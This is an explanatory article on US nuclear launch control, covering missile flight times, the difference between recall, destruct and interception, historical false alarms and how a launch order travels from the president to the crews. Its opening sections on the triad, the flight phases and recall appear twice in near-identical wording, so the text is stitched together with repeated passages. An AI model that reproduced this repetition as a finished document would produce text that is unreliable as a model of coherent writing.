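# Nuclear launch control and whether a launched weapon can be stopped

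## What a nuclear launch involves and what it would mean to stop one

Nuclear launch control is the set of arrangements by which a state decides whether to fire its nuclear weapons, sends that decision to the crews who would carry it out, and prevents anyone else from firing them. Nine states have nuclear weapons. Much of the subject is secret. The public record is fullest for the United States, so most open writing describes American practice.

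A long-range nuclear missile takes about half an hour to fly from one continent to another. Nobody can call it back during the flight, and as far as the public record shows, no nuclear-armed missile carries a device that would let its owner destroy it on the way. People can therefore control the weapon only before launch, when they read the warning sensors, give or withhold the order, check the codes and turn the keys. Where in that chain does human control lie? A similar question has come up about artificial intelligence, since people may start an AI system and later find it hard to shut down. Whether what is true of the missile is also true of AI systems is an open question.

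### Missiles, submarines and bombers

The United States has three kinds of long-range nuclear force, which strategists call the triad. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) are kept ready on land and are usually defined as having a range above 5,500 km. The United States keeps its ICBMs in underground silos, while Russia and China keep some of theirs on mobile launchers. A ballistic missile climbs briefly under power, then coasts to its target like a thrown stone. Submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) work the same way but are launched from underwater. Bombers carry bombs or cruise missiles, which are small pilotless aircraft that fly through the atmosphere under their own power.

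*A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (Winnefeld, 2019) describes ICBMs as the quickest to respond, submarine missiles as the most likely to survive an attack, and bombers as the most flexible. Winnefeld is a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, the US-Canadian organisation that watches for attacks on North America. He would keep all three because, he argues, no enemy could destroy them all at once.

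Nuclear delivery systems differ most in how long they take to reach their targets. von Hippel (2024), in *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers*, gives 30 minutes for an ICBM and half that for a submarine missile, which can be launched much closer to its target. A bomber flying 10,000 km at the speed of an airliner, roughly 900 km/h, takes about eleven hours. Cruise missiles are also slow and can fly for hours after a bomber releases them (Frankel, *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, 1990). Because ballistic missiles arrive so quickly, a national leader has only minutes to decide on a response.

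Russia and the United States each have about 1,500 warheads deployed on long-range ballistic missiles, by von Hippel's count. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) estimates that a single warhead detonated over a major US city could kill a million people and reduce 100 square miles to rubble.

### One missile, thirty minutes

To reach a target 10,000 km away in half an hour, an ICBM must average about 5.5 km per second over the ground, roughly twenty times the speed of an airliner. It gains nearly all of its speed at the start of the flight.

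During the *boost phase*, the rocket engines burn and the missile climbs out of the atmosphere, leaving a bright plume that satellites can detect. This phase lasts three to five minutes for current ICBMs, according to the American Physical Society, though the time depends heavily on the rocket's design. North Korea's liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 burns for an estimated 289 seconds, and its solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 for about 170. When the last engine cuts out, the missile is moving at around 7 km per second, and its speed and direction at that moment largely determine where it will come down.

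The next phase, *midcourse*, is a long unpowered arc through space. The re-entry vehicle, a cone that protects the warhead from the heat of the final descent, separates from the spent rocket. Some missiles carry several such cones and a small manoeuvring stage that releases them towards different targets. With no air to slow them, burnt-out stages, scraps of insulation and any decoys travel along the same path as the warhead. Midcourse flight takes 20 to 30 minutes on the routes that the American Physical Society examined. It would take up about 25 minutes of a 30-minute flight, so nearly all the time in which anyone might reconsider the launch comes after the engines have stopped.

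The *terminal phase* begins when the re-entry vehicle enters the atmosphere, at an altitude of about 100 km, and lasts less than a minute. The vehicle would reach the ground in 14 seconds if it fell straight down at 7 km per second, but it takes longer because it descends at an angle and the air slows it.

A submarine-launched missile goes through the same phases in about half the total time. Several states are developing warheads that depart from the simple arc by manoeuvring or gliding during the later part of the flight. The ability to steer themselves does not mean they can take instructions from the country that launched them.

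### Recall, destruction by the owner, interception

People who ask whether anyone could stop a launched nuclear weapon may have any of three things in mind.

*Recall* means ordering the weapon to turn back unused. This is possible today for bombers, because the crew can hear the order and obey it, but not for ballistic missiles.

*Destruction by the owner* means sending a coded signal that makes the weapon blow itself up or otherwise disables it in flight. Von Hippel writes that US test missiles with dummy warheads carry the equipment for this, but missiles with nuclear warheads do not.

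*Interception* means the target or one of its allies destroys the incoming weapon from outside. The United States has interceptors in Alaska and California for this purpose, but the American Physical Society found that no missile defence yet developed has been shown to work against realistic ICBM threats.

Recall, destruction by the owner and interception are easy to confuse, but the distinction matters because they depend on different people. A recall needs someone, or something, that can receive the order after launch and act on it. Destruction by the owner needs no crew, but the owner must have built in a destruct device beforehand, must find out in time that the launch was a mistake, and must still be able to reach the weapon by radio. Interception needs nothing from the owner, but it doesn't restore the owner's control. A government that had fired by mistake would be hoping for its adversary's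 defences to succeed.

The ability to recall bombers offers less reassurance than it may seem to. Winnefeld notes that bombers make up only a small portion of US nuclear striking power, that the Air Force rarely puts them on alert, and that nobody can guarantee their communications in a war. Recall also becomes impossible once the crew releases its weapons. According to Frankel, neither cruise nor ballistic missiles had a remote-destruct device when they carried nuclear warheads. A cruise missile is in the air for hours, so its owner would have time to reconsider but no way to stop it. A launch is therefore irreversible partly because nobody has built a way for nuclear missiles to receive a countermanding order, and not only because of their speed.

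The US president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons and can rescind the order until the weapons are launched.

### The system that carries the order

The system for all this is called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), a primer from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, defines it as the people, equipment and systems that let the president make informed nuclear decisions that others can carry out.

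## What a nuclear launch involves and what it would mean to stop one

Nuclear launch control is the set of arrangements by which a state decides whether to fire its nuclear weapons, sends that decision to the crews who would carry it out, and prevents anyone else from firing them. Nine states have nuclear weapons. Much of the subject is secret, and most open writing describes American practice because the public record is fullest for the United States.

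A long-range nuclear missile takes about half an hour to fly from one continent to another. Its owner cannot call it back during that time, and as far as the public record shows, no nuclear-armed missile carries a device that would let its owner destroy it in flight. People can therefore control the weapon only before launch, when they read the warning sensors, give or withhold the order, check the codes and turn the keys. Which of these steps actually gives them control? A similar question arises for artificial intelligence, since people may start an AI system and later find it hard to shut down. It is an open question whether the answer for missiles also holds for AI systems.

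### Missiles, submarines and bombers

The United States has three kinds of long-range nuclear force, which strategists call the triad. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) are based on land and are usually defined as ballistic missiles with a range above 5,500 km. A ballistic missile coasts to its target like a thrown stone after a short powered climb. The United States keeps its ICBMs in underground silos, while Russia and China keep some of theirs on mobile launchers. Submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) work the same way but are launched from under the sea. Bombers carry either bombs or cruise missiles, which are small pilotless aircraft that fly through the atmosphere under their own power.

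In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, Winnefeld (2019) describes ICBMs as the quickest to react, submarine missiles as the most likely to survive an attack, and bombers as the most flexible. Winnefeld is a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, the US-Canadian organisation that watches for attacks on North America. He defends this triad by arguing that no enemy could destroy all of it at once.

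Nuclear weapons differ greatly in how long they take to reach their targets. Von Hippel (2024), in *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers*, gives 30 minutes for an ICBM and half that for a submarine missile, which can be launched much closer to its target. A bomber flying at the speed of an airliner, roughly 900 km/h, takes about eleven hours to cover 10,000 km. Cruise missiles also take hours, according to Frankel (1990) in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*. The short flight of ballistic missiles leaves a national leader only minutes to decide on a reply.

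Russia and the United States each have about 1,500 warheads on long-range ballistic missiles, by von Hippel's count. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study from the main organisation of US physicists, estimates that a single warhead exploding over a major US city could kill a million people and reduce 100 square miles to rubble.

### One missile, thirty minutes

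An ICBM fired at a target 10,000 km away must average about 5.5 km per second over the ground to arrive in half an hour, roughly twenty times the speed of an airliner. It gains nearly all of its speed at the beginning of the flight.

During the *boost phase*, the rocket engines burn and lift the missile out of the atmosphere, producing a bright plume that satellites can see. This phase lasts three to five minutes for current ICBMs, according to the American Physical Society, though the time depends heavily on the rocket's design. North Korea's liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 burns for an estimated 289 seconds, and its solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 for about 170. When the last engine cuts out, the missile is moving at around 7 km per second, and its speed and direction at that moment largely determine where it will land.

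The *midcourse phase* comes next, a long unpowered arc through space. The warhead sits inside a re-entry vehicle, a cone that separates from the spent rocket and protects the warhead from the heat of descent. Some missiles carry several such cones and a small manoeuvring stage that releases them towards different targets. Burnt-out stages, scraps of insulation and any decoys drift along the same path as the warhead because there is no air to slow them. Midcourse flight takes 20 to 30 minutes on the routes the American Physical Society examined. It would take up about 25 minutes of a 30-minute flight, so nearly all the time in which anybody might reconsider the launch comes after the engines have stopped.

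The *terminal phase* begins when the re-entry vehicle reaches the atmosphere, at an altitude of about 100 km. An object falling straight down from there at 7 km per second would reach the ground in about 14 seconds. A real warhead takes longer because it descends at an angle and the air slows it, but it still takes less than a minute.

A submarine-launched missile goes through the same phases in about half the total time. Several states are working on warheads that can manoeuvre or glide instead of following a simple arc, but a warhead's ability to steer itself does not mean that it can receive commands after launch.

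### Recall, destruction by the owner, interception

People who ask whether anyone could stop a launched nuclear weapon may mean quite different things.

*Recall* means ordering the weapon to turn back unused. This is possible today for bombers, because the crew on board can receive and obey the order, but not for ballistic missiles.

*Destruction by the owner* means sending a weapon in flight a coded signal that makes it blow itself up or otherwise disables it. Von Hippel writes that the US puts the equipment for this on test missiles with dummy warheads but not on missiles with nuclear warheads.

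*Interception* means that the target or one of its allies destroys the incoming weapon from outside. The United States has interceptors in Alaska and California, but the American Physical Society found that no missile defence has been shown to be effective against realistic ICBM threats.

Recall, destruction by the owner and interception depend on different people, so the distinction matters. A recall needs a crew that can act on the owner's change of mind. Destruction by the owner needs no crew, but the owner must have built a destruct device into the weapon, must learn in time that the launch was a mistake, and must still be able to reach the weapon by radio. Interception needs nothing from the owner, but it doesn't restore the owner's control either, so a government that had fired by mistake would be hoping for its adversary's defences to succeed.

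The ability to recall bombers is less reassuring than it may seem. Winnefeld notes that bombers make up only a small portion of US nuclear striking power, that they are rarely on alert, and that nobody can guarantee their communications. The chance of recall also ends once the crew releases its weapons. Frankel's statement that no nuclear-armed missile had a remote-destruct device covered cruise missiles as well as ballistic ones. A cruise missile may fly for hours, but without such a device its owner could not stop it after a change of mind. So speed alone doesn't explain why a launch is irreversible. Stopping a weapon in flight requires a built-in way for it to receive a countermanding order, and as far as outsiders know, no nuclear missile has one.

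The US president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, and can rescind that order until the missiles launch.

### The system that carries the order

*The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) defines NC3 as the people, equipment and systems that let the president make nuclear decisions that are both informed and executable. The primer, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, gives the Pentagon's list of five NC3 functions: monitoring the situation, planning, supporting decisions, directing the forces, and keeping those forces trained and maintained. Besides carrying out a strike, directing the forces officially includes terminating the use of nuclear weapons and disabling them. With a ballistic missile, both are possible only while the missile is still in its silo or submarine.

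The system has more than 250 components: early-warning satellites and radars, centres that interpret the sensor data, fixed and mobile command posts, and the cables, radios and satellite links that reach the crews. Nobody designed it as a whole, and it grew programme by programme. In one of the earliest programmes, the United States and Canada built a line of 57 radar stations around the Arctic to detect Soviet bombers. They completed it in 1957, and by that year the Soviet Union had an ICBM, which those radars could not detect.

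In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), the political scientist Peter Feaver argued to a US Senate committee that people are the most important part of nuclear command. He divided the system into hardware, software and "wetware". Hardware includes permissive action links, the coded locks that keep a weapon unusable until someone enters the right code. Software includes the rules about who holds the codes. Wetware is the people, from the president down to the launch crews. Feaver observes that engineers could have built a system decades ago that launches without any human decision, but every generation of strategic leaders has thought the idea foolhardy. Dumbacher explains in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that US policy still reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for humans, which rules out handing it to an AI system.

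### Always and never

Governments require nuclear weapons to always work when the proper authority orders their use and never to work otherwise, whether through accident, theft or a rogue officer. Feaver calls this the always/never dilemma.

Both demands have a safety argument behind them. The argument for "always" is that an unreliable arsenal can make war more likely. Deterrence depends on an enemy believing that an attack would bring unbearable retaliation. If the enemy thinks a first strike could leave the other side's arsenal unusable, it has a strong reason to strike early in a crisis. The argument for "never" is more obvious. Even one unintended detonation would be a disaster, and it might set off an exchange that nobody could stop.

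A measure that helps meet one demand often makes the other harder to meet. Giles David Arceneaux and Feaver examine the main trade-off in a chapter of Narang and Sagan's *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (2022). A leader who fears losing contact with the forces can give lower commanders the ability to fire on their own. The forces can then respond faster and still fire if the leader is killed, but fewer people have to agree before a weapon is used. A leader who fears a rogue launch can instead keep codes and approvals at the top, but a strike on the capital may then prevent any launch at all.

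Adding communication channels makes a launch order more likely to arrive during an attack, but it also adds places where a false order might get in. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has an even chance of cutting any one channel. With a single channel, the launch order fails to arrive half the time. With five independent channels, all of them fail only one time in 32, but each of the five needs its own guard against false orders.

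Some safeguards have little effect on readiness. US warheads contain sensors that block a detonation unless the weapon has gone through the spin, acceleration and change of altitude of a real flight. A proper launch produces those conditions, so the sensors guard against the detonation of an accidentally dropped bomb without making a launch much harder. A coded lock is more of a problem because it depends on a message from elsewhere, which may not arrive in a war. Feaver distinguishes a system that fails safe from one that fails "impotent", but a lock whose code never arrives can do both at once. A signal to destroy a missile in flight would raise the opposite worry, that an enemy might learn to send it.

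Arceneaux and Feaver note that no leader can deliver a nuclear weapon personally, so every state has to give the physical ability to somebody lower down before it can strike. Some states do this in peacetime, others as a crisis begins, and others only after serious fighting. Political control that looks firm on an ordinary day may therefore be much looser by the time it is needed. Tightening the rules also has limits. Feaver describes a "paradox of control" in which commanders who find restrictions unworkable invent ways around them, and the people at the top don't find out or don't fully understand what has changed.

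Scott Sagan concluded in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that the US military had been "asked to do the impossible", and that during the Cold War it handled the task worse than the public knew but better than anyone had a right to expect. He blamed the inherent limits of organisations rather than incompetence. Feaver is somewhat more hopeful, because earlier leaders found improvements that made neither side of the dilemma worse. He most favours reforms that give a president and advisers longer to deliberate while keeping the weapons usable. If a president wants to reply before incoming warheads land, however, no such reform can extend deliberation beyond the warheads' flight time.

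## The minutes between a warning and a launch decision

The first warning of a missile attack comes from US satellites, whose infrared sensors can detect the heat of a missile's plume shortly after the motor lights. Sunlight, the aurora and jet afterburners can look similar, so the system compares each detection with the recorded signatures of known missiles. A few minutes later, ground radars track the missile itself as a separate check. Hart and Goldwater (1980) described this process to the US Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, and the United States still uses it. Specialists call it *dual phenomenology* because an attack has to show up in two physically different ways, as heat and as a solid object.

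Crews at the warning centres must then pick a launch out of the background noise, work out whether the missile threatens anything the United States wants to protect, and pass the result to the command centres. Hayes (2026) describes this work in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, drawing on a 2011 manual that US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, released with parts blacked out. According to the manual, no adjustment can eliminate false reports. For short-range missiles in a war zone, commanders accept more of them to get faster warnings. For an attack on North America, the manual requires "unambiguous" warning, a standard that Hayes thinks real data seldom meet.

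A detection that looks threatening or puzzling leads to a conference call. Hart and Goldwater described three levels. In a *missile display conference*, duty officers at four command posts looked at the data together. If a threat seemed possible, a *threat assessment conference* brought in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and crews began preparing aircraft and command posts to escape. A *missile attack conference* would have added the president. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 147 display conferences about possible threats to North America, roughly two a week, but only four threat assessment conferences. Nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

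If a warning reaches the president, aides must first connect the president to the command system and verify the president's identity. According to Winnefeld, the president is then briefed on the attack and what the enemy may want from it, and then on the possible replies and what each would do to civilians, neighbouring countries and allies. The president may want advisers who are hard to find. The president must also consider whether the attack is real, and Winnefeld, who has watched many exercises, thinks a president would very probably be unsure.

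### How many minutes are left

The time budget below is an illustration. The three minutes for assessment come from Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and nuclear command specialist quoted by von Hippel. The five minutes for launching come from an article in War on the Rocks, a US defence publication. The other entries are assumptions.

| Step | 30-minute flight (ICBM) | 15-minute flight (submarine missile) |
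| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellites detect and report the launch | 1 | 1 |
| Crews assess the report | 3 | 3 |
| Commanders confer and reach the president | 5 | 5 |
| Officers brief the president | 3 | 3 |
| Crews receive the order and launch | 5 | 5 |
| Minutes left for the decision itself | 13 | −2 |

By these numbers, a president would have 13 minutes to think about an ICBM attack. A submarine attack would leave no time unless officers skipped steps or did several at once.

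Waiting for radar confirmation leaves less time to respond to an ICBM attack too. The first big warning radars gave about 15 minutes' notice, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. The radars are newer now, but the curve of the Earth still hides a missile from them early in its flight. With 15 minutes' notice and five minutes set aside for launching, a president who insisted on radar confirmation would have about 10 minutes for everything else.

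Published estimates differ largely because they use different start and end points. Andrew Brown, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, subtracts only the time for the launch procedure, two minutes for ICBMs and twelve for submarine missiles. That leaves 18 to 28 minutes for the whole system, of which the president gets at most 12. Blair, in The Japan Times (2017), allowed the president at most 10 minutes, and von Hippel (2024), in *The Author Responds*, says less than 10. Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp of MIT, in War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*, estimate 20 minutes for land-based missiles and as little as zero for Russian submarines close to the US coast.

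In 1979, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, believed there would be three to seven minutes between a warning and a launch decision, the lowest figure for the Cold War. The figure may have come from a coastal radar network of the 1960s, which gave the same amount of warning of a submarine launch.

All these estimates assume that the president wants to fire the ICBMs before enemy warheads can hit them. Missiles on submarines don't have this deadline, because the submarines are hidden at sea.

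### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. The US military prefers the term "launch under attack", which misleadingly sounds as though bombs have already gone off. The Canadian Network to Abolish Nuclear Weapons' *Terminology* quotes the Pentagon's definition, which places the launch after warning and "prior to first impact".

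The pressure to launch early comes mostly from silos, because they cannot move and an enemy knows where they are. In the 1970s some American strategists feared that Soviet missiles would soon land within about 1,000 feet of their targets, close enough to destroy a hardened silo. The Pentagon proposed to shuttle 200 new missiles among 5,000 shelters on 8,000 miles of special road. Nevada and Utah refused to host them, so the Pentagon put 50 of the missiles in existing silos and adopted launch under attack as an "interim" measure, von Hippel writes. Soviet archives later showed that the missiles were still not that accurate by 1991, but the interim measure remains in place.

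General George Lee Butler, who led Strategic Command from 1992 to 1994, said that planners wanted to be sure of destroying 80% of the enemy's nuclear forces. They found they couldn't promise this if the president waited for the first enemy warheads to land, so they built a process that pushed the president towards launching before then.

Official US policy keeps the option to launch on warning but does not depend on it. The Biden administration's 2022 policy review states that US forces can withstand an initial attack and still retaliate. Dumbacher's explainer for the Council on Foreign Relations adds that a president is not required to launch when sensors report incoming missiles. Strategic Command rejects the phrase "hair-trigger alert" for the same reason. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports that the Pentagon is replacing many of the systems that support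 a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

Russia's published doctrine, which President Putin revised in November 2024, lists reliable data about a ballistic missile launch against Russia among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. That allows launch on warning without committing Russia to it. Gebara (2026) noted in testimony to a US House committee that New START, the last agreement limiting US and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Either country may now deploy more warheads, including more to aim at the other's silos.

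There is less evidence about China. Wikipedia's *Launch on warning* cites reports that some Chinese forces moved towards launch on warning in the early 2020s. It also cites a Chinese military text that implies the practice is compatible with China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. China has built large new fields of silos in the same period, which gives it a reason to fire early that it didn't have when it relied on mobile missiles.

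### What has set off false alarms

Some false alarms began with a real object. In October 1960 a radar at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the system reported a missile attack. Officers quickly realised the report was false, according to the National Security Archive.

On 3 October 1979 a radar on the US West Coast detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile heading for the sea off Oregon. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) describes the conference call that followed. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, listened to NORAD repeat its "high confidence in the system" while he wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained. The Pentagon duty officer considered bringing in Brzezinski and the defense secretary but held off, because no second radar had seen the missile and the predicted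 impact time was passing. Five days later Odom urged Brzezinski to get launch under attack withdrawn. He argued that the warning systems weren't good enough, and that US missiles would in any case land on empty Soviet silos.

On 9 November 1979, a computer put data simulating a mass Soviet attack on NORAD's live displays. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. According to Gates, a minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive says that the data came from software used to test NORAD's computers and that NORAD was never able to reproduce the failure. It therefore considers most retellings distorted, because they blame someone for loading the wrong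 training tape.

Officers at other command posts could check the alarm because they received satellite and radar data directly as well as through NORAD. They noticed contradictions within a minute, and the conference dismissed the attack in under six, according to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts it at eight minutes. Either time may have been longer than the system's designers intended. Blair reported that in the two most frightening false alarms, crews took eight minutes instead of the prescribed three to cancel the warning, and their superiors fired them for it.

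The launch decision never reached Carter, but parts of the story remain in dispute. *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019) says that US bombers and missiles went on full alert, and the Union of Concerned Scientists says that bomber crews boarded their aircraft. But Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and no nuclear force had moved to a higher alert. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board. Brown had reason to defend his department, and the headline of a later National Security Archive posting says NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway".

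A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarms of June 1980. To check the lines, NORAD continually sent the other command posts test messages in the same format as a real warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and ICBMs, showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and 18 seconds later they showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD could not see the fault because it had no display of what it was sending. Within minutes, officers at all the command posts decided that the data were wrong because no sensor had detected a launch, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. The fault recurred on 6 June while engineers were trying to reproduce it, and bomber crews went back to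 their aircraft.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was "in no way" close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly before anyone did anything irrevocable. Crews had started the bombers' engines to avoid losing the aircraft on the ground, and they could shut the engines down again. In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, Huessy uses the senators' findings to argue that critics of ICBMs have exaggerated these incidents. The senators did worry, though, about whether officers confused by stray data could have recognised a real attack if one had followed.

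The Soviet Union's best-known false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when its satellites registered sunlight reflected from clouds as five American missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. The Canadian Network to Abolish Nuclear Weapons describes an unnamed officer, evidently Petrov, whose career ended in disgrace because he had not followed orders. Petrov controlled no missiles, and superiors who checked the radars would have seen no attack, so popular accounts that credit him with single-handedly preventing a war may overstate his role. It is hard to guess how his superiors would have reacted, since documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior Soviet officials feared a Western first strike that year.

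On 25 January 1995, Russian radar detected a rocket rising off Norway, from waters where US missile submarines patrolled. The rocket carried instruments for studying the aurora. Norway had told the Russian foreign ministry about the launch, but the message never reached the military. President Yeltsin's "nuclear briefcase", which he could use to authorise a strike, went into alert mode for the first time. After about eight minutes, a few minutes before the deadline to respond, officers could see that the rocket was heading out to sea. The briefcase's activation doesn't show that Yeltsin was about to order a strike.

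### How much to believe an alarm

Even an excellent sensor produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how strong the effect is. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000. A sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. The probability that an alarm means an attack is then

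(0.00001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.01.

Over 100 million such days, attacks would come on 1,000, and the sensor would detect 990 of them. It would also give about 100,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

If a second sensor of the same quality makes errors unrelated to those of the first, a warning from both is much more reliable than a warning from one. Both sensors would detect about 980 of the 1,000 attacks, but they would give a false alarm together on only about 100 days, so the chance of a real attack when they agree is about 91%.

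That figure holds only if the sensors fail independently. If one false alarm in ten has a cause that triggers both sensors, both will give false alarms on about 10,000 of the 100 million days instead of 100, and the chance that an attack is real when both report one falls back to about 9%.

A single cause has disabled warning channels that were supposed to be independent. In November 1961, Strategic Air Command lost every line to NORAD and to the warning radars at once. Because the lines were thought to be separate, the only apparent explanations were an enemy attack or an extraordinary coincidence. Bomber crews started their engines. A bomber already flying near Thule then radioed the radar station there and learned that nothing had happened. A small fire had cut the lines at a relay station in Colorado that they all ran through. The simulated attack that appeared on NORAD's screens in 1979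 was dangerous for a similar reason, because it included the evidence that would normally confirm a launch. An intruder in the network could do the same on purpose. Russia, by contrast, at times had only one kind of sensor, because for some years after the Soviet collapse it had too few satellites to watch every approach.

Political tension also changes the calculation. If the chance of attack on a given day really were 1 in 100, an alarm from one sensor would mean an attack about 91% of the time. Officers are right to take a crisis into account, but they have to guess the chance of attack, and fear can inflate their guess. Petrov faced his alarm at a time of high tension. In 1979 tension was low, which seems to have helped. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says it made officers sceptical from the start.

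A warning can also be misleading even when two sensors detect a real missile. War on the Rocks points out that neither sensor can detect whether the warhead is armed, and that Russia has run test flights from a base that also houses nuclear missiles.

### Ways to gain time

Supporters of prompt launch worry about what a president might lose by waiting. A study by IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, lists three situations in which speed could help: when the United States needs to restore deterrence after a nuclear strike, when it could destroy enemy weapons before they are used, and when its own forces or command system are about to be destroyed. In 2010, the Obama administration decided against making missiles slower to launch because it feared that in a crisis each side would race to make its missiles ready again, and that one might attack before the other had finished.

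Montoya and Kemp dispute that waiting would greatly weaken US retaliation. They ran 10,000 simulations of each of four Russian attacks on the 400 US silos, assuming that every Russian missile worked perfectly. About 205 US missiles survived when Russia aimed one warhead at each silo, and about 102 survived when it fired every ballistic missile it had deployed. They estimate that 300 of the 400 US missiles would be needed to cover Russia's nuclear bases and silos, which would be mostly empty after an all-out attack. That leaves about 100 other targets, which the roughly 102 surviving missiles could cover even without the some 1,000 warheads on submarines. If Russia held some missiles back, some of its silos would still be worth hitting, so there would be more targets to cover.

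They also argue that launch under attack makes retaliation more likely only when the warning is false, since a president would respond to a real attack anyway. This argument is the most sharply disputed, and it holds only if someone with authority and a working link to the forces both survive the first explosions.

Von Hippel would remove the pressure by retiring the ICBMs. William Perry, defense secretary under President Clinton, also favored retiring them and called them some of the most dangerous weapons in the world, because they could start a nuclear war by accident. Submarines could wait out an attack, and bombers could take off on warning and still turn back. Winnefeld would keep the ICBMs because they insure against a technical failure in the other forces and preserve the option of an immediate reply.

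His own proposal is to let the president "decide under attack". A president who was unsure of a warning could order a strike that would begin a few hours later, using submarines, bombers and whatever ICBMs survived. If the warning proved false, the president would cancel the strike. If the attack was real and killed the president, the strike would go ahead. An enemy could not escape retaliation by destroying the leadership, and the president would not have to make a final decision based on the first few minutes of data.

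Winnefeld sees one remote danger in a delayed launch order. A false warning could prompt the order, and then the command system could be lost, or the president could be lost with no successor at hand, before anyone can cancel it. He calls the odds minuscule. They are higher if the failures share a cause, such as a cyberattack that both plants the false warning and cuts the lines needed to cancel the strike. A broken link to the forces normally prevents a launch, but after a delayed order it would let the launch go ahead.

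## How an order becomes a launch and who can still halt it

A president's decision to use nuclear weapons goes to a command centre and then to crews in underground launch centres and submarines, who make several checks before launch. Someone could refuse or a code could fail to match at almost every step, but nearly all the checks test whether the order is genuine, and very few give anyone a chance to ask whether it is a good decision.

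### The president and the command centre

The president's sole authority over nuclear weapons rests mostly on custom. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces that authority to a 1948 National Security Council paper. Defenders of sole authority usually cite the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief. When the first bombs fell, nobody had settled who had the authority to order their use. The secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved the order to bomb Japan in July 1945, and the documents contain little evidence that President Truman was involved. Truman took charge of any further use that August. According to Dumbacher, he wanted to limit what his generals could do, whereas people now worry about the lack of limits on the president.

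A military aide follows the president everywhere with the "football", a briefcase weighing about 40 pounds. It holds communications equipment and a book of ready-made strike plans. Officials simplified the book after President Carter complained that it was too dense to use in a hurry. The president can pick a plan, ask for a new one if there is time, or do nothing.

Before giving a launch order, the president must prove their identity. A duty officer at the Pentagon reads out a sequence of letters, and the president gives the correct response from a plastic card called the "biscuit", according to Blair, Philippe and Weiner (2020) in *Right of Launch*. The card only identifies the president, though people often call it "the nuclear codes". The military has always held the codes that authorise a launch, according to Blair (2020) in *Loose cannons*. A president without the card might struggle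 to give a valid order, and cards have gone missing. Hospital staff threw President Reagan's away with his clothes after the attempt on his life in 1981, and President Clinton reportedly lost his for months.

The president doesn't need anyone else's agreement to order a launch, and the Congressional Research Service states that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication", not the chain of command. The defense secretary also has no formal part in the launch procedure, although under federal law the chain of command normally runs through that office. Blair thought this was because a clause in the law lets the president direct otherwise.

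In April 2026 Larry Johnson, a former CIA officer, claimed on a podcast that a senior general had stopped President Trump from using the nuclear codes. IBTimes UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* reported that nobody had corroborated the story and that the White House called it false. No officer formally has the power to veto a president's launch order.

### From the message to ignition

The command centre turns the president's choice into an emergency action message, reportedly about 150 characters long. It contains the strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes, and codes that unlock the weapons. Knight-Boyle estimates that the centre could send it within a minute. The message goes directly to the crews and the other command posts at the same time, so a senior officer who was not on the president's call may learn of the order only when the crews do.

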